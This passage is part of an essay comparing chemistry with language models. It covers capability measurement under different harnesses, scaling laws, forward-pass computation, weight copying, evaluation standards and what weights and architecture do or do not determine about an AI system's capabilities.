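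Chemical properties and capabilities also both need suitable conditions to show. Quartz produces a voltage when squeezed, but nobody could tell this from a crystal lying on a table. Conditions can also affect the size of the effect. Acetic acid is far stronger in one solvent than in another, and GPT-6 Astra scored far higher under one harness than under another. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a property is absent, unless the tester had good reason to think the conditions were right.

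Both fields need higher-level descriptions even though the lower level determines the facts. Krakauer and colleagues point out that engineers can build a bridge without quantum mechanics, because the strength of the steel captures what they need to know about its atoms. Simon and colleagues propose studying networks at three levels, which they call physics, biology and psychology. The physics is a mathematical theory of training, the biology is the study of mechanisms inside the trained network, and the psychology covers the network's capabilities, personality and goals.

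Some higher-level laws for networks already exist. A language model's loss falls in a regular way as developers add weights, data and computation. Simon and colleagues list these *scaling laws* alongside Boyle's law, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas. Nobody can yet reliably calculate in advance how steeply the loss will fall, so scaling laws, like the Madelung rule in chemistry, rest on observation. They also describe only loss, and knowing a model's loss isn't enough to determine which tasks it can do.

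### Six differences

The comparison fails in several places, but most of the failures concern how people can explain or predict a system, and only some concern what determines its properties.

| | Chemistry | Language models | What the difference affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic description | A few universal laws | Billions of numbers for each model | Explanation |
| Exact calculation | Soon becomes infeasible | Routine for a single input | Explanation |
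| Order of discovery | Higher-level theory came first | Lower level known from the start | Explanation |
| Copying and editing | Nature limits both | Easy for anyone with the file | Explanation, and how easily people can test supervenience |
| Standard of success | None for a boiling point | People choose one | Supervenience, for some capabilities |
| What the base omits | The molecule's own state | Input, harness and surroundings | Supervenience |

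### Universal laws and particular numbers

Schrödinger's equation is the same for every molecule, and applying it to C₈H₈ requires only a short list of the molecule's particles. A language model's core function depends on billions of separate numbers, which differ from one model to another.

Krakauer and colleagues call systems like a quartz crystal *knowledge-out*, because simple interactions between atoms produce a useful property that nobody designed. They call language models *knowledge-in*, because training has to put the information in.

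A simple experiment by Jan K and the other seminar members shows how particular a model's "laws" can be. They had an OpenAI model called ada write sequences of coin flips, allowing it only the tokens for 0 and 1. The sequences ended in 0 much more often than in 1. Once the model had written the same digit four or five times in a row, it tended to keep repeating it, whereas real coins have no memory of earlier flips. Another model might well produce different patterns, but real coins follow the same laws everywhere.

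The difference is smaller if we compare a network with a large biological molecule instead of a law. The human genome has about three billion letters in a four-letter alphabet, or about six billion bits, and evolution has adjusted it over a very long time. It is still a chemical object governed by the same few laws. A network's architecture and the rules of arithmetic are similarly short and general, while the weights hold the detail.

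Simon and colleagues give another reason to think that a network's particular weights may matter less than they seem to. Image generators with quite different architectures, trained on the same data, can produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. Networks' internal representations also tend to become more similar as the networks get larger and better, although the degree of similarity depends on how researchers measure it. If such regularities are widespread, a theory could explain what networks have in common without mentioning any one network's weights.

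Working chemists don't rely only on universal laws either. B3LYP, a popular formula in density functional theory, mixes several ingredients in proportions that chemists chose partly by fitting experimental data. *Position* (2026), which argues for using machine learning in quantum chemistry, says that it is often unclear how these proportions affect the formula's predictions, and that the formula succeeds because its errors happen to cancel. It is even harder to see how an AI system's weights produce its capabilities.

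None of this affects whether weights and architecture fix capabilities, because a long list of numbers can determine a result as completely as a short equation.

### Calculation and experiment

A forward pass takes little computation compared with quantum chemistry. In a *dense* model, which uses all its weights for every token, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. A model with 7.6 billion weights needs about 15 billion operations per token, or 15 trillion for a prompt of 1,000 tokens, which a modern AI chip can do in a fraction of a second. The attention mechanism adds more operations, especially for long texts. *Mixture-of-experts* models send each token through only some of their weights. Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, has 235 billion weights but uses about 22 billion per token, so it needs about 44 billion operations per token.

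Doubling the number of weights in a dense model roughly doubles the computation, but an exact calculation for a molecule can take billions of times more computation when the electrons and orbitals double. *Position* notes that the exact problem is QMA-hard. This means, roughly, that it is at least as hard as any problem whose solution a quantum computer could check quickly. Most computer scientists expect that even quantum computers can't solve every case efficiently.

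The paper concludes that a simple explanation that always works may not exist. This is a worst-case result, like the theorems about finding circuits, so a particular fact can still have a simple explanation. For example, chemists can use hydrogen bonds to explain why acetic acid is stronger in water than in dimethyl sulfoxide, without exactly solving the equations for either liquid.

Running a network is closer to doing a chemistry experiment than to solving Schrödinger's equation. A chemist who heats styrene in a flask also learns what happens in that one case, without having to calculate it. Running a network happens to be an exact calculation as well as an experiment, so being able to do that calculation is a smaller difference between the two fields than it first seems.

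One correct answer about tungsten doesn't show whether the model knows the symbols for other elements. To predict capabilities, people who study networks therefore have to combine experiments with theory, much as chemists do.

### Which level came first

Dmitri Mendeleev published his periodic table in 1869, nearly thirty years before physicists discovered the electron. By the time Schrödinger published his equation in 1926, chemists had long been using structural formulas and atomic weights, so physicists could test quantum mechanics by checking whether it explained what chemists already knew.

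With neural networks, people knew the lower level first because they built it. Simon and colleagues point out that nothing about the learning process is hidden, so the obstacle to a theory is complexity. Even so, they describe the training and use of large models as "more alchemy than science".

*Fundamental Components of Deep Learning* (2024) uses the same comparison. Early chemists made practical progress without knowing what matter is made of, and deep learning researchers also progress by experiment. But chemistry now has a theory that predicts new phenomena, while neural network architectures have no equivalent of the periodic table. The paper also compares the search for one architecture that can solve any task to the alchemists' search for a remedy that could cure any disease.

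The alchemy comparison is slightly misleading because alchemists knew neither level, while AI researchers know the lower one completely. The steam engine, which Simon and colleagues also mention, may be a better precedent. Engineers built working steam engines before anyone had a theory of heat and work, and those engines helped motivate thermodynamics.

Parts of a higher-level theory for networks are already useful. When developers train a model, they choose a *learning rate*, which controls how far each step moves the weights. In the usual set-up, the best learning rate changes as the network gets wider. Theorists worked out a different set-up in which the best rate stays nearly constant, so developers can find a good value on a small, cheap model and use it for a large one.

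Some of the theory might also come from people who study language. Jan K suggests using the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, one of which is that speakers should give as much information as necessary and no more. If a prompt includes the sentence "There are two bottles of wine on the table," the continuation is unlikely to mention a third, even though the sentence would also be literally true of a table with three. These are only tendencies, and a model writing a con artist's words would break some of them. Chemists could not have borrowed a theory this way, because molecules don't imitate anything that people already understood.

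The order of discovery affects how people explain capabilities, but not what the capabilities depend on. For example, water's properties depended on its electrons before anyone discovered electrons.

### Copies and edits

Anyone who has a model's weights can make a perfect copy, change one number, see what happens and change it back. Chemists can't make an electron's charge 1% larger to see how a bond changes, and quantum mechanics rules out exact copies of an unknown quantum state.

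On the other hand, chemists hardly need to copy anything, because all electrons are alike and a drop of water contains more than 10²¹ molecules of the same kind. They can also make limited edits. If they replace some of a molecule's hydrogen atoms with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, a reaction that breaks those bonds usually slows down, so chemists can infer which bonds are involved.

Being able to edit weights makes ablations possible and mainly helps with explanation. Being able to copy them matters more for supervenience, because it produces two things with exactly the same base. Philosophers usually have to imagine such pairs, as they do with zombies, but an engineer can copy a file and run the two copies under different harnesses to test directly whether the harness makes a difference.

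### Standards of success

A liquid boils when its vapour pressure equals the pressure around it, a condition that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. To determine whether a model can name chemical symbols, someone has to decide which answers count as correct and how many the model must get right.

Some chemical properties also depend on limits that people chose. Under the United Nations' system for classifying chemicals, a liquid counts as flammable if its vapour can catch fire at 93 °C or below. Toxicologists often use the *LD50*, the dose that kills half of a group of test animals, and choosing half is like METR choosing 50% for its time horizon. Once people have set the limit, the facts determine which substances meet it. Similarly, once people have fixed the questions, the marking scheme and the required success rate, they can ask whether weights and architecture determine which models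 pass.

The comparison is harder to apply when a capability is judged by a standard that refers to the world. If chemists changed tungsten's symbol to Tu next year, the model would still write "W" and would now be wrong even though its weights hadn't changed, whereas tungsten's boiling point would stay the same.

Whether a substance is poisonous depends partly on what consumes it. Theobromine, which is found in chocolate, is much more dangerous to dogs than to people. "Poisonous" is therefore a wide property, meaning one that depends on something outside the thing that has it. "Able to give the current symbol for tungsten" is also wide, because it depends on which symbol chemists currently use. "Poisonous to dogs at this dose" is more like "writes 'W' after this prompt", because it states what the property depends on. Weights and architecture alone don't fix an AI system's wide capabilities,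 just as a molecule's structure alone doesn't fix whether it is poisonous.

### What each base leaves out

Cubane and styrene have the same Hamiltonian but different quantum states. A quantum state belongs to the molecule, so adding it to the supervenience base gives a better claim that is still about the same molecule.

The weights and architecture leave out the input, the harness and the surroundings, which are not part of the network. As in chemistry, adding what was left out gives a better supervenience claim, but here the claim is about a system larger than the network. The Hamiltonian's failure to fix a substance is therefore a poor model for the weights' failure to fix what an AI system does.

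For a single answer, leaving out the input is like leaving out a molecule's starting state, as someone who prefers the law comparison could point out. Nobody could predict "W" from the weights without knowing the prompt, just as nobody could predict a molecule's future from its Hamiltonian without knowing its state. But a capability already covers many inputs. The claim that a model can name chemical symbols is about what it would do with a whole set of prompts, so a copy can have the capability without having received any of them.

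The comparison so far leaves out the harness, whose best counterpart in chemistry is the solvent. Acetic acid has a definite strength in each solvent, so chemists give one value for water and another for dimethyl sulfoxide. ARC Prize likewise published separate scores for GPT-6 Astra under each harness, and both scores could be facts about what the same weights do in stated conditions.

A solvent, however, usually contains no information about the reaction it supports, while a prompt or a harness can contain a complete chess program. Chemistry has something similar only in unusual mixtures. The same amino acids can form an enormous variety of proteins if the flask also contains *ribosomes* (the structures that assemble proteins in cells), an energy supply, the necessary helper molecules and a strand of RNA that determines the order in which the amino acids join. A chemist would not list every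 possible protein among the things that amino acids can make by themselves. Similarly, the ability to play chess should not be attributed to a model that is following a chess program in its prompt.
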